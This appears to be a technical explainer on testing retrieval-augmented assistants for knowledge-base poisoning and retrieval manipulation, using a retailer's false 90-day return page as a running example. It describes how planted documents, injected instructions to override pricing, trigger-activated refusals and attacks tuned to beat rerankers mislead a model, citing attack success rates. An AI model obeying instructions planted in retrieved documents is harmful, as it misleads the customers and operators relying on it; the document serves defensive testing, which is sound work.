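# Testing RAG systems for knowledge-base poisoning and retrieval manipulation from their outputs alone

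## What a RAG system does and what an outside tester can see

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Companies use such systems to answer questions about material the model was not trained on, such as product manuals, internal policies or case files. The answers depend on the documents and the lookup as much as on the model, so someone who slips a false page into the collection, or steers the lookup towards the wrong page, can change the answers without touching the model.

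The company that runs the system can search its document store for such a page. Outside testers often don't have that access, so they have to send questions and infer the store's contents from the answers.

Suppose an online retailer gives customers 30 days to return goods, but its support assistant's collection contains a planted page that lists 90 days. When a customer asks how long she has to return a jacket, the assistant answers "90 days".

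### From stored document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator fills the knowledge base, the collection of documents that the system can look up. Software splits each document into pieces, usually a few sentences or paragraphs long, and the system then handles these pieces instead of whole documents. Splitting can cause trouble even without an attacker. If a page has the heading "Holiday offer, December only" and the split falls just below it, the piece with the 90-day window no longer shows that the offer was limited to December.

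An embedding model, which is a neural network, then turns each piece of text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial with small experiments, used vectors of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, although no single number has a meaning a person could read. A vector database stores the vectors, along with details such as each piece's source and who may read it.

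The customer's question goes through the same embedding model. The retriever, the component that picks the stored pieces most relevant to a question, then compares the question's vector q with the vector d of a stored piece, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine is 1 when both vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. In an invented example with two numbers per vector instead of 768, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the retailer's true returns page is (0.96, 0.28), the planted page is (0.6, 0.8) and a page on delivery times is (0, 1). Because all four vectors have length 1, each page's cosine with the question is the sum of the products of their matching numbers: about 0.94 for the true page, 0.96 for the planted page and 0.60 for the delivery page. A retriever that passes on the two closest pieces includes both return windows,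 but one that passes on only the closest piece includes just the planted page, so the true page has no effect on the answer.

The retrieved context is the set of pieces that the retriever picks for one question. The application puts these pieces and the question into a prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from the pieces, and sends it to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Some systems also print citations under the answer.

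The cosine formula doesn't measure whether a piece is true or who may read it. Eric therefore says that when several customers share one store, the software should first exclude every piece the user has no right to read, and only then rank the rest by similarity. Searching the whole store and deleting other customers' results afterwards risks breaking the separation between customers.

### Several causes, one wrong answer

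Knowledge-base poisoning means placing false or manipulative documents in the knowledge base to change answers. The retailer's 90-day page contains only a false fact, but a planted page can also contain instructions. *LLM08 Vector Embedding Weaknesses*, a practitioner's guide, describes a similar invented case in which an attacker uses a partner's upload rights to submit a "product update" that prices the enterprise tier at $0 a month. The update also includes a note with instructions for the model to recommend this tier and override all earlier pricing. The false price changes the answer if the model merely repeats its context, while the note takes effect only if the model also follows instructions it finds in documents.

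Retrieval manipulation means making the retriever return documents it should not, or miss documents it should return. Every document involved may be genuine. Suppose the retailer gives its trade customers 90 days under a separate contract, and someone removes the label that keeps trade terms out of consumers' results. The assistant again answers "90 days", this time from an accurate document that does not apply to the customer who asked. In practice the two attacks overlap, because a planted page has no effect until the retriever returns it, and an attacker may plant a page mainly to push the true one out of the few closest matches.

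The same answer can appear without an attacker. The retailer may have offered 90 days last winter and never taken the page down. Old content can also persist after its source is removed. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Eric withdrew a contaminated document, but the model kept receiving the old content as long as nobody rebuilt the search index. A tester who still gets "90 days" a week after the retailer deleted the planted page may therefore be seeing the effect of an old index rather than a second attack.

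The fault may also lie with the model. The generator may receive the correct page and misstate it, or receive nothing useful and supply a figure that many shops use. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance. Its 2026 account of misinformation, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, lists hallucinations (fluent inventions), ambiguous prompts and biased data among the causes. All of these can occur without a document store, and therefore without poisoning. Retrievers also return the wrong page without any tampering, for instance when the trade terms and the consumer terms use almost the same words.

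The customer cannot tell these cases apart and has little reason to care, but the retailer needs to know which one occurred because each requires a different fix. Poisoning requires deleting the page and finding out who uploaded it, a stripped label requires fixing permissions, a stale page requires rebuilding the index, and a model error requires changing the prompt or model.

### Three levels of access

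How many of these causes a tester can separate depends on what the tester may look at. Output-only access means being able to send questions and read answers, including any citations that the system shows, with no view of the store, the retrieved context or the logs. A more generous arrangement adds the retrieved context for each question. Full access opens the store itself, together with the records of what the retriever returned and who changed which document. For the retailer's assistant the difference looks like this:

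| Cause | Answer | Retrieved context | Store and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | "90 days" | Planted page | Upload by an account with no business writing policy |
| Retrieval manipulation | "90 days" | Genuine trade terms | Missing or altered access label |
| Stale document | "90 days" | Last winter's page | Old date, ordinary author |
| Model error | "90 days" | True page, or nothing relevant | Nothing amiss |

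The answer column is the same in every row. The retrieved context helps distinguish a model error from the other causes, because if it contained only the 30-day page, the 90 came from the generator. It is less useful for telling a planted page from a stale one, since both are text with the wrong number, and a tester needs the document's history to do that. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging every document addition, change and deletion, with the source, the identity behind the change, the time, and an ID with a version or a content hash (a fingerprint of the text). Such a log would link the 90-day page to an account and a date.

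Even full access doesn't reveal every problem. The practitioner's guide with the $0 price also describes a user who reads documents meant for other people by asking for them. The query looks normal in the log because nobody configured the system to withhold those documents from that user.

A tester who sees only a RAG system's outputs may still be able to learn what it retrieved by asking the assistant to repeat the passages it received. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security vendor, reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks includes retrieved policy text among the hidden material that users may be able to extract, and that OWASP advises developers to assume they will. The assistant's reply is weak evidence, however, because a model can invent a passage or withhold one. AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, includes among its warning signs a model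 that refuses to repeat something it demonstrably received. The firm says that establishing what the model received takes "either the trace or a carefully designed inference". The trace is the record of what passed between the components. Output-side checks, which judge only what the system returns to the user, are attempts at that inference.

Permission to add documents is separate from permission to read them. A tester who can't see the document store may still be able to upload a file, as any supplier can, and watch for effects. AppSec Labs tests the document intake pipeline by submitting files that cause the parser to fetch something further, then checking whether a request reaches a listener the tester controls. This evidence doesn't come from the system's answers. Conversely, a tester with access to every log may not be allowed to plant anything in a live system.

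Testers often have access only to a system's outputs. A company that buys a hosted assistant gets a chat window or an API, and the vendor runs the rest. An outside auditor works within a contract, and the vendor may treat its prompts and retriever as trade secrets. Confidentiality is hardest to get around when several customers share a document store, because logs and retrieved context may contain other customers' documents, and showing them to a tester would be a leak.

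Tooling also accounts for some of it. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* documents DeepTeam, an open-source tool that simulates attacks on language model applications. In the basic set-up, the user writes one function that takes text and returns text. DeepTeam needs no description of the system behind the function, because a malicious user would not have one either. The same test can therefore run against almost any system. But a function that returns only text discards the retrieved context, even when the tester is the operator and has that context stored on disk.

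### OWASP's category

Security teams usually file these problems under a heading from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the most serious risks in software built around large language models. The 2025 edition had "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in eighth place. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in the way a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors, and lists five risks:

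1. **Unauthorized access and data leakage.** Poor access controls let the model retrieve and disclose personal or proprietary material.
2. **Cross-context information leaks and federation knowledge conflict.** Where several groups share a vector database, one group's documents can surface in another group's answers. OWASP puts contradictions between sources under the same heading, along with cases in which the model clings to what it learned in training despite newer retrieved text.
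3. **Embedding inversion attacks.** An attacker works backwards from stored vectors and recovers much of the original text.
4. **Data poisoning attacks.** Bad data arrives through insiders, prompts, data seeding or unverified suppliers.
5. **Behavior alteration.** Retrieval changes the model's manner. OWASP's example is a person overwhelmed by student debt who gets correct repayment advice from which the sympathy has gone.

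The OWASP category covers different kinds of weakness, and output-side testing can detect only some of them. Embedding inversion works on the vectors themselves, so a tester who reads only answers learns nothing about it. OWASP also uses "poisoning" more loosely than the definition above, because it includes accidents. The retailer's forgotten holiday page could qualify, so a finding of "data poisoning" in an audit that follows OWASP's wording does not by itself imply an attacker. An output-only tester cannot confirm that the recommended defences exist, because they are all inside the system (partitioned stores, vetted sources, review of combined data and tamper-proof retrieval logs).

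OWASP (2026) published the next edition at the start of August 2026, and the category fell one place to ninth, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows. Invicti describes its scope as unchanged. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP, describes the category as covering the technology beneath RAG, AI memory and semantic search. It also warns that attackers may be able to infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication controls are in place, which is relevant to shared stores.

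The lower rank is weak evidence of a lower risk. In this edition, OWASP combined its community vote with recorded incidents for the first time. According to Invicti, the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of the 7,714 had enough detail to classify. An incident enters such a database only if somebody notices it and traces the cause. A planted page that makes a system confidently answer "90 days" may never be recorded, or may be recorded as misinformation. That category rose from ninth to seventh in the same edition and ranked much higher in the incident data than in the vote.

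OWASP also publishes an *AI Testing Guide*, which contains 32 tests. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and lists its four layers as application, model, data and infrastructure. No test title mentions the knowledge base or the retriever. The closest is "Testing for Embedding Manipulation", in the application layer, which also has tests for indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions that reach the model through outside content), sensitive data leaks and hallucinations. Three other titles concern poisoning of training sets, fine-tuning and the model at runtime, whereas the retailer's planted page leaves the model itself unchanged. To test a RAG system with the guide, a tester has to combine several entries.

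### How test tools cover the category

Makers of test tools have divided the category in different ways. Confident AI also publishes DeepEval, the evaluation library beneath DeepTeam. DeepEval's older documentation, Confident AI's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, described the category but offered no test for it. It also wrongly described the problem as flawed or biased vectors in a model's training, whereas OWASP's concern is a store that the model consults after training. The documentation listed the checks that would have helped the retailer under other headings. Factual errors and unsupported claims were under Misinformation, and session leaks, in which information from one user's session or documents appears in another user's answers, were under Sensitive Information Disclosure.

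Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the guide to another open-source tool, does assign three groups of tests to the category. Access-control probes check whether a user can reach records or functions that their role should not allow. For tests with injected instructions, the tester names the slot in the prompt that holds untrusted text, and the tool fills it with hostile content. For planted documents, the tool rewrites files around a goal such as extracting API keys (the passwords that programs use). The tester adds these files to the knowledge base, and a scan checks for the effect.

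Of the three, only the access-control probes work with output-only access. Injecting instructions requires control over part of the prompt, and planting documents requires write access to the store. The retailer wants to know whether its store already holds a poisoned page, but a planted-document test measures whether such a page would change the system's answers. A system with a clean store can therefore fail the test, and one that already holds the 90-day page can pass. Promptfoo files its session-leak test under "Sensitive Information Disclosure" and its hallucination test under both "Data and Model Poisoning" and "Misinformation", so a tester who runs only the vector category gets neither test.

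DeepTeam has a preset for the 2025 OWASP list that automatically maps each category to checks and attacks. Confident AI says its catalogue has more than 50 kinds of vulnerability. Those closest to the retailer's problem are Misinformation, which covers factual errors and unsupported claims, and Cross-Context Retrieval, which covers access to data across isolation boundaries. Another check, Indirect Instruction, concerns hidden instructions in retrieved content. Despite its name, DeepTeam's "Context Poisoning" attack puts false background into the tester's own message and doesn't change any document in the store.

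By the same reasoning, a tester can check for factual errors, unsupported claims and leaks instead of inspecting the store. If a planted page misleads the generator, an answer should contain a wrong or unsupported statement, and if the retriever crosses a boundary between customers, an answer should contain another customer's data. A tester who finds one of these symptoms still has to consider every row of the table above.

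DeepTeam uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. The judge checks each answer against a grading instruction and returns pass or fail with a reason. The share of passes is the system's score for that vulnerability. Judges make mistakes, but in the retailer's case the judge may also lack the information it needs. "90 days" is a fluent, courteous and plausible answer, since many shops offer it, and nothing in the question or the answer shows that this shop allows 30 days. A judge given only those two will probably pass it. The judge also needs a reference answer that the tester has confirmed from a source independent of the system, such as the terms printed on the retailer's receipts.

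## How a planted document becomes a wrong answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first knowledge-base poisoning attack on RAG systems and derived two conditions for its success. The retriever has to pick the planted text for the attacker's chosen question, and the generator has to give the attacker's answer once it has that text. The attacker could add texts to the knowledge base but could not read it or query the model. In a store of 2,681,468 genuine passages, five planted texts per question made the system give the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, a share researchers call the attack success rate.

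Planting five texts per question favored the attacker in that experiment because the retriever passed on only five pieces, so the planted texts could fill the whole context. The retailer has one bad page among many good ones, so experiments with a single planted document per question are closer to its case. Their success rates vary far more.

### The chain as a product

In a running system, two further things have to happen before retrieval. Write I for the event that the software indexes the page, S for the event that its false claim survives splitting in one usable piece, R for the event that the retriever puts this piece into the retrieved context, and B for the event that the generator believes it and gives the claim as its answer. The chance of a visible effect on one targeted question is then

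P(I, S, R, B) = P(I) × P(S | I) × P(R | I, S) × P(B | I, S, R)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's 90-day page has a 0.9 chance of entering the index, a 0.8 chance of surviving the split after that, a 0.6 chance of retrieval and a 0.5 chance of belief. The product is 0.216, so the customer sees "90 days" about one time in five, even though no single link fails more than half the time.

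The factors have to be conditional because the links depend on one another. For example, a piece that lost half its text in splitting usually matches the question less well. The formula counts only wrong answers that the planted page causes, so it excludes any cases where the assistant says "90 days" for one of the other reasons in the table above.

Someone who reads only a RAG system's answers can measure how often an attack succeeds end to end, but not how often the planted page is retrieved or how often the attack succeeds once it is. If 20% of trials give a wrong answer, the retriever may return the page every time while the generator repeats its claim one time in five, or the retriever may return the page one time in five while the generator repeats its claim every time. The first system needs a better retriever, and the second needs a generator that is less likely to repeat false claims.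 *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a study of single-document attacks, therefore reports all three rates separately.

### Indexing and splitting

The attack fails at the first step if a reviewer rejects the upload, the software cannot read the file, or nobody has rebuilt the index since the page arrived. In the last case, which is the reverse of Eric's stale index, a test can pass on the day of the upload and fail a week later. Attack experiments are little help in estimating how often this step succeeds, because researchers normally put their planted texts straight into the index. The success rates that follow therefore apply to pages that are already indexed.

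Splitting does more damage than early studies suggested. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's match to the question remains after the split. Their measure divides the similarity of the best single piece c by the similarity of the whole document D:

retention = max s(q, c) / s(q, D)

A value near 1 means that one piece provides the whole match. For 100 planted documents cut into pieces of size 128, three earlier attacks had median values between 0.30 and 0.34, and every document fell below 0.70. The researchers estimate that a piece at 0.70 reliably survives the later ranking step described below. With pieces of size 512, the medians were about 0.39 higher, close to that threshold. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack to account for the splitting. Its median was 0.81 at size 128, and only 7% of its documents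 fell below the threshold.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in complete systems. They write that others had overlooked it partly because the usual test documents are too short to need splitting. Their own system split documents into pieces of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the generator the best three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the strongest earlier attack succeeded 54% of the time, while their own attack, which they had trained to withstand splitting, succeeded 88% of the time. Larger pieces slightly weakened their attack, because its short text then shared a piece with more of the surrounding innocent text.

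In a third study, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran 432 combinations of pipeline settings. Neither piece size nor overlap was among the five strongest influences on any of their three retrieval measures. This is limited evidence that splitting is unimportant, because they compared only pieces of 512 and 768 tokens, and each planted text was a single paragraph that would probably stay whole at either size.

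This link offers the retailer little protection, because "Customers may return any item within 90 days" is one sentence and nearly every split leaves it intact. A longer attack may get through only in part. In the earlier example of the $0 enterprise tier, a split between the false price and the instruction to recommend the tier could produce answers with the wrong price and no recommendation. A tester who looks only for both together might miss the wrong price.

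### Retrieval and reranking

Once a piece is in the store, it competes with every other piece for a place in the context. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested only this retrieval step, without generating answers, on 623 queries from two public test collections. With a retriever that combined keyword and semantic search, a single planted document that repeated the query reached the top ten for every query in SciFact and for 88.9% of queries in the other collection.

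Planted documents can also push genuine ones out of the results. With five planted per query, 45.3% of the SciFact queries had no relevant genuine document left in the top ten. The same retriever had already missed the genuine evidence for 33.7% of queries in the clean store, so the attack added about 12 percentage points. A single planted document added fewer than two. With ten places to fill, one bad page rarely removes the true one, and the generator usually receives both "30 days" and "90 days". If a system passes on only the closest piece, as in the cosine example, the planted document must displace the genuine one to reach the generator.

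A planted page can surface for questions its author never had in mind, and it can fail when the question it targets is reworded. For longer queries, Sung and colleagues found that planted texts sharing about a fifth of the query's significant words reached the top ten 39.5% of the time (with five texts per query), and texts sharing two fifths did so 89.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues, who measured final answers instead of retrieval, found that earlier attacks lost a further 40–50% of their success when the targeted question was reworded, while the team's own attack lost 7%. So the retailer's assistant might say "90 days" when asked how long a customer has to return a jacket and "30 days" when asked about the deadline for sending one back.

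The retriever's settings also affect whether it passes on planted text. In experiments by Pereira and colleagues, passing on five pieces instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by about 9 percentage points. A retriever that follows links between documents lowered that chance by about 17 points compared with plain keyword search.

Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate piece and keeps the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, had a retriever fetch 100 candidates and a reranker keep five. They had trained the reranker on ordinary documents from the same field and had never shown it an attack. It still removed most of the planted texts, of which there were five per question:

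| Attack | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reranker comparing the question and the text more closely. A planted text that contains the question verbatim has a vector very similar to the question's, but the words around the question often don't fit it. Their own attack, tuned against the reranker, raised the success rate back to 72.2%, and to 58.6% with a single planted document.

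Hu and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf reranker helped much less, lowering their attack's success only from 88% to 78%. It reordered pieces that the retriever had already chosen, so a planted piece could drop in rank and still reach the generator. In the other study, the reranker picked five pieces out of 100 and could exclude a planted one. A vendor that says its system "uses reranking" could mean either arrangement.

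### One planted document in four systems

In the last step, the model treats the planted document as true. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured this by giving the same planted documents to four kinds of RAG system, all running on GPT-5-mini. The 921 questions came from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions, and the store held about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of roughly 100 words each. Korn kept only questions for which the retriever found a correct passage among its top ten, so each system had good evidence available before the attack. Korn also dropped questions whose "wrong" answer was arguably right.

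The plain system retrieves ten passages once and answers from them. In the agentic system, the model decides what to search for and can search again. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue, and a further call to the model sums up the arguments. In the recursive system, the model searches a selection of typically about 2,600 passages by writing code and calling itself on parts of the text.

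Each system answered every question three times, once with a clean store, once with one ordinary false passage added, and once with one document from the optimised attack CorruptRAG-AK added. The ordinary passage states a wrong answer in encyclopedic style, as an outdated or mistaken page would. The optimised document argues for the same wrong answer, but it also closely matches the question and describes sources with the correct answer as out of date. The 12 experiments produced 11,052 answers, which an LLM judge sorted. A later section covers how well the judge did this.

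| System | Correct, clean store | Ordinary passage retrieved | Success if retrieved | Success overall | Optimised attack, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | about 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | about 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | about 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | about 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

Korn put the planted texts directly into the index, at about the length of the passages already there. The first two links therefore hold by design and only retrieval and belief are left. For the ordinary passage in the plain system,

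0.615 × 0.521 ≈ 0.320

against a measured 32.8%. The small gap is informative. In counts, the retriever returned the passage for about 566 of the 921 questions, and the system gave the attacker's answer to about 295 of those. Korn's total is 302. In roughly seven cases, then, the system arrived at the attacker's answer without having received the attacker's text. Rounding or grading errors may explain some of them, but a language model can also reach a plausible wrong answer unaided. From outside, those seven look exactly like the other 295.

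The retriever returned the optimised document practically every time, so the 83.0% figure almost entirely reflects how often the system believed the document. The attack success rate against the plain system rose by 50.2 points between the two attacks. To find out why, Korn compared the two texts on the questions for which the retriever returned both. More persuasive wording accounted for 32.2 points of the rise and better retrieval for the remaining 18.0. Wording accounted for 30.2 of the 34.5 points in the agentic system, and for nearly all of a much smaller rise in the recursive one. In the debate system, the added persuasion made no measurable difference once the retriever had returned a planted text, and the system failed about half the time with either version.

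Korn's results don't show how much of the recursive system's resistance comes from careful comparison and how much from dilution, since one planted text among 2,600 passages has less weight than one among ten. Dilution probably doesn't explain all of it, because the recursive system repeated the ordinary false passage less often than the plain one did, even though its larger selection included that passage more often.

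### What the same poison looks like from outside

An attack success rate is not quite the rate at which a user sees a wrong answer. Korn's judge also recorded whether each answer committed itself, and the counts under the optimised attack look rather different from the headline percentages:

| System | Attack successes | Answers committed to something wrong | Hedged between answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
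| Plain | 764 | 668 | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Agentic | 423 | 270 | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Debate | 478 | 14 | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| Recursive | 249 | 269 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

In three of the systems, attack successes outnumber committed wrong answers, so Korn's measure of success must include many hedged answers that give both the false claim and the true one. Some of the recursive system's wrong answers were not the one the attacker wanted. The agentic and recursive systems differ by 19 points on attack success but produced almost the same number of committed wrong answers.

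Poisoning is hard to detect from the debate system's outputs. The attack was counted as successful on more than half of the questions, but the system committed to something wrong in only 14 of the 921 answers. The visible symptom was indecision, which is hard to attribute to poisoning because the system hedged on 29.6% of questions and gave no answer to 11.7% even with a clean store. Korn's version also performed well below the published original, so these figures describe one implementation, not debate systems in general.

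The wording of a wrong answer sometimes hints at its source. Korn searched the wrong answers for phrases typical of the optimised document, such as remarks that other sources are outdated. At least one appeared in 34% of the plain system's wrong answers, 39% of the recursive system's and 63% of the agentic system's. If the retailer's assistant adds, unprompted, that older pages wrongly give 30 days, that is worth following up, but it is weak evidence because a real change of policy would produce the same remark.

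Two features of the experiment suggest that the retailer could fare worse. Natural Questions covers public facts, many of which GPT-5-mini had probably learned in training. Korn notes that such knowledge may have helped it resist, but no model has learned this shop's return window. The correct answer, "30 days", is also short, and questions with short factual answers tended to fail in all four systems, while those with longer answers in several parts failed less often.

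The agentic system's 45.9% is not an upper limit either. *KidnapRAG* (2026) also reports that agentic systems resist older attacks, because repeated searching lets them pass over weakly relevant documents. It then describes an attack designed for these systems, in which several planted documents jointly steer the successive searches. This attack consistently outperformed earlier ones across several agentic systems, without access to their internals.

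### How far success rates carry over

Whether the model accepts a planted claim also depends on the other texts in the store. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks and 7 defences on a common set-up with 100 targeted questions per type of attack. They also enlarged each test collection twice by adding texts that contain the correct answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate of CorruptRAG-AK fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%, and that of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. In the original collection, most questions had only one correct text among the five retrieved, which left room for planted ones.

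According to this result, the retailer is most exposed if its return window appears on only one page. If the 30 days also appear in the FAQ, the order confirmation and the text on each product, a planted page has to outweigh all of them. A tester can therefore start with questions about facts that the operator has probably written down only once.

PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time in this benchmark, against 97% in the original paper, so a success rate from one test may not hold in another. Zhang and colleagues think the gap probably comes from using a different language model, because the original is no longer available. A plain injected instruction succeeded 94% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models. Among defences, filters that look for unnatural text had almost no effect, while a method that combines filtering with a check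 for conflicts between sources cut the success rate of most attacks on the Natural Questions dataset to 5% or less.

Even a high rank in the search results predicts little about whether a planted document will change the model's answer. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited every attack to one planted document per question. On Natural Questions with a small Llama 3 model, PoisonedRAG's planted document ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 32%. The paper's own attack, which presents the false answer as a recent development that several authorities accept, ranked first for only 47% of questions but succeeded on 88%. Across three question sets and four models, its success ranged from 61% to 91%. These rates come from very small stores, with only 115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, so retrieval was nearly guaranteed. They are therefore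 better evidence of how often a retrieved document changes the answer than of how often the full attack would succeed.

The retailer therefore can't use any published rate to predict how often its own assistant would repeat a planted page. The experiments are more useful for learning which conditions raise or lower the chance and what a successful attack looks like.

### From fault to symptom

The symptom described so far is a specific false answer, which is what most researchers study. Attackers may have other goals, and the answers then look different.

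When a question has no agreed answer, a planted text can slant the reply. Hu and colleagues tested this on controversial public issues. A clean system gave negatively slanted answers to 6% of the questions, and their attack raised this to 60%. Two earlier attacks designed to slant answers reached at most 10%, partly because the retriever often failed to return the planted texts. In the retailer's case, a customer who asks which of two kettles is better would always get an answer favoring the same brand, even though every sentence in it could be true.

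A planted text can also make the system refuse to answer. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, three such attacks on Natural Questions made the system decline between 59% and 87% of the targeted questions. Two defences that change how the model handles its sources nearly eliminated these refusals but helped much less against false answers. A refusal contains no false claim and looks like ordinary caution. Pereira and colleagues count abstentions, correct answers and manipulated answers separately, which is useful because a drop in correct answers alone doesn't show which of the other two has grown.

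Trigger-dependent attacks have no effect until a particular word or phrase appears in the question. The benchmark's three examples all try to make the system refuse to answer, and they succeeded on 99%, 35% and 0% of the Natural Questions questions that contained the trigger. The two weaker attacks had done better in their original papers. When such an attack works, a tester can ask hundreds of questions without the trigger and see nothing wrong.

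Injected instructions produce less predictable symptoms because the effect depends on what the instruction says. It may be a false answer, as in the benchmark, or a recommendation, a link or a change of manner. Zou and colleagues considered injected instructions a poor method of poisoning because they contain nothing designed to get them retrieved and are easier to detect. But in the later benchmark they outperformed PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, 94% to 62%. The reranker results above suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the pipeline.

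A RAG system can also answer from another customer's document, a fault that requires no attacker or false text and that attack benchmarks leave out. If the assistant quotes the retailer's trade terms to a consumer, the error is visible because the consumer's own terms differ. A leaked delivery address is harder to detect because the address itself is correct.

The table lists each fault with its visible symptom and marks what a check for factual errors would miss. That check compares the claims in an answer with a reference answer. An answer copied from a poisoned page would pass a different test, which checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved documents. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) points out that current evaluation metrics give good scores to a system that faithfully repeats a planted document.

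| Fault | What the answers show | Would a check for factual errors miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted false answer | A definite wrong answer to a few questions, or a hedge between the true answer and the false one | No, if the tester asks an affected question and has a reference answer; a hedge may slip through |
| Slanted opinion | One-sided answers to questions with no agreed answer | **Yes**, since each statement can be true |
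| Induced refusal | "I don't know" in reply to questions that the store can answer | **Yes**, if the check grades only the claims an answer makes |
| Trigger-dependent behaviour | Normal answers until a certain word or phrase appears in the question | **Yes**, unless a test question happens to contain the trigger |
| Injected instruction | An unrequested recommendation, link or change of manner, sometimes with a false claim | **Partly**: it finds the false claim but not the unwanted behaviour |
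| Document from another customer | Accurate details that belong to someone else | **Yes**, unless the details contradict the customer's own |

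## Checking answers for factual errors

The simplest check on outputs is to compare the assistant's answers with answers the tester already knows are right. If the assistant wrongly says a customer has 90 days to return a jacket, the terms printed on the retailer's receipts are enough to show the error. To find out why the answer is wrong, the tester asks for the same fact many times and in several wordings, then looks at which wrong answers come back and which wordings produce them.

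### Choosing questions and reference answers

Testers can start with the facts that someone could gain from changing. An attacker has little reason to plant a page about the year the retailer was founded, but might profit from a false refund rule, price, bank account or support number. Among these, the first to check are those the operator probably wrote down only once. The choice matters because the check covers only the facts the tester asks about. If customers ask about 1,000 facts and an attacker has corrupted three of them, a random sample of 100 has only about a 27% chance of including at least one corrupted fact.

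Reference answers can come from independent sources such as receipts, signed contracts and the employee who sets the returns policy. The retailer's website is a poor source if the knowledge base copies its pages, because one false edit to a page would then corrupt both the answer and the reference.

It also helps to list the wrong values that innocent mistakes would produce. For the return window, these include last winter's 90 days, the trade customers' 90 days and whatever other shops commonly offer. A correct answer can be ambiguous too, since 30 days is so common that a model could guess it without receiving any page. Unusual values make better tests. A model is unlikely to guess a true return fee of $4.35, so a correct answer suggests that the true page reached the model. A wrong fee of $7.80 that recurs across answers is also hard to explain as a guess at what shops usually charge.

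### Asking and grading

Each repeat needs a new session, because within one conversation the earlier answer usually becomes part of the next prompt and the model may copy it. Each wording should be one a customer would use, and it shouldn't contain a figure, because a question like "Do I really have 90 days?" puts the false number into both the search and the prompt.

Graders need more categories than right and wrong. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes a factual test with four grades: correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted. A RAG tester also needs a category for answers that hedge between the true value and a false one. Such answers were common in some of Korn's poisoned systems.

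The tester should record the exact wrong value as well. DeepTeam's score is a pass rate, so 20 failures that all give "90 days" lower it by the same amount as 20 failures with 20 different figures, even though the two results suggest different causes. Searching the answers for a fixed phrase is unreliable, because a search for "90 days" flags "we no longer offer 90 days" and misses "three months". An LLM judge with the reference answer can handle both cases, though a person should still read the failures.

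### What automated probes ask

DeepTeam and Promptfoo can generate test questions automatically. DeepTeam doesn't need a prepared dataset, and Confident AI says the tool generates attacks from the vulnerability types the user selects. Users can limit DeepTeam's Misinformation test to factual errors, according to Confident AI's *Misinformation*.

This is convenient, but a tool without information about the retailer is unlikely to generate a question about its return window. It might generate one about a medical myth or a historical date instead. The assistant would then answer from the model's general knowledge or decline the question as off-topic, and it could pass every question of this kind with the 90-day page still in its store.

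DeepTeam can also disguise its questions, for example as verse or in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. This helps test whether a model's refusals can be bypassed, but it can make a factual check miss a planted page. A disguised question has a different vector from a customer's plain one, so the retriever may not return that page.

According to Promptfoo, its hallucination test instead generates requests that contain known inaccuracies and checks whether the system fulfils them. For the retailer, such a request might ask how to use the shop's lifetime exchange guarantee, which doesn't exist. An assistant that explains how to use it is prone to making things up. But even an assistant that corrects the customer may repeat the claim on the 90-day page when asked an ordinary question about returns, because that question contains nothing false to correct.

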